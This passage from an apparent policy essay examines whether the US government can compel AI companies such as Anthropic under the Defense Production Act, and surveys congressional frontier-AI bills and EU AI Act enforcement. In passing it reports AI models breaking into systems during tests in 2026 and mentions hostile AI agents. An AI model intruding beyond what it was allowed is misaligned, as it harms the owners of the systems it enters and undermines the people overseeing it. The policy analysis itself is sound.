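Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. In April, officials at some agencies were also negotiating for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It is hard to believe that officials thought the company might sabotage its products if they were also trying to obtain its most powerful one.

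The designation made refusal expensive, but it could not force Anthropic to run Claude for a purpose the company rejected. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted its terms. Switching suppliers works as long as several companies have similar models. If only one company had a system able to stop a particular attack, the government would have no other supplier to turn to.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to help?

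The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the US government the power to compel AI companies. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In February Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Amodei replied that this contradicted the Pentagon's other threat, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a security risk.

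How far the act reaches depends on what the government demands. There are four main possibilities, from the easiest to the hardest to justify:

1. The company serves the government first, using a model that it already sells.
2. It supplies a version without the usual restrictions.
3. It hands over the model weights.
4. It runs the model itself in an operation that it opposes.

The first is an ordinary use of the act. If an attack caused a shortage of computing power, the government could probably require Anthropic or OpenAI to serve a defence agency before other customers.

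The second is much less certain. Supporters could cite March 2020, when Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the order is weak evidence that the act can force a company that objects. A closer comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI relied on a different law and dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to write code that weakens its own product.

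The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders also let a supplier reject some orders, unless Commerce directs otherwise. A supplier may refuse if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A model kept for internal research fits the second condition almost exactly. If Commerce ordered the company to supply it anyway, the company would probably go to court.

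Handing over the weights would give the government lasting control of a product that the company might never have sold. The government would argue that the weights are just another item it can order. The company could reply that the act governs which customers a supplier serves first and does not authorise the government to take over the company's most valuable property.

The fourth demand resembles a takeover of the company. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without using the procedures Congress had provided. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do this. A president who wanted to take over a data centre would therefore need a statute that clearly allowed it.

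Even a valid order might come too late, because a company normally has several working days to accept or reject a priority order, and a hostile AI agent might do serious damage within an hour. The government can penalise a company that disobeys, but it cannot easily stop engineers from resigning, and a complex system may not run without them. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

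If a government expects to need a private company's system in an emergency, a contract signed beforehand is more reliable than the act. The contract could name the officials who may give the order, the tasks the company will perform and the tasks it may refuse. It could also require joint exercises so both sides find out in peacetime whether the system works.

### Proposals in Congress and rules in Europe

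As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when developers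 release new models every few months.

Requiring approval before release would not have covered the 2026 intrusions, because the models involved were still being tested. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering the early stages of activation, such as testing, because evaluators inside the companies could have seen the tests.

In a June essay published days before the Fable directive, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November outline would let the government act earlier, by blocking risky training, placing evaluators inside the leading companies and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

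*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The danger is real because Anthropic can afford expensive tests more easily than a new competitor can, and its staff would probably help design them. The plan applies only to leading developers, which reduces the burden on small ones but would not protect a start-up that was about to catch up. However, companies can also influence the government without formal rules. In June, a few phone calls from Amazon and other companies led to the withdrawal of a competitor's product within about a day.

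Since 2 August, the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before it imposes a fine, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. These protections are much stronger than anything Anthropic had in June, but they make the process slower.

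The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over their models' break-ins during tests. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government's own reserve system.

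| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to forbid | Power to order use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force | None | None |
| Export controls | In force; legally doubtful for remote access | Access by foreign nationals | None |
| Supply-chain designation | One struck down in August | Purchases by the government and its contractors | None |
| Defense Production Act | Untested on an unwilling AI company | None over releases | Likely for models already on sale; doubtful for others |
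| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Proposals | Dangerous models | None apparent |
| Amodei's outlines | Proposals | Deployment and risky training | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Sale of models in the EU | None |

None of these measures appears to name an official who may order a held-back system into use, or to specify what evidence that official would need. The Defense Production Act gives the president a general power over defence orders but does not regulate what an AI system may do once it is running. If an attack came this month and only a company's system could stop it, the president would probably have to ask the company's chief executive to activate the system.
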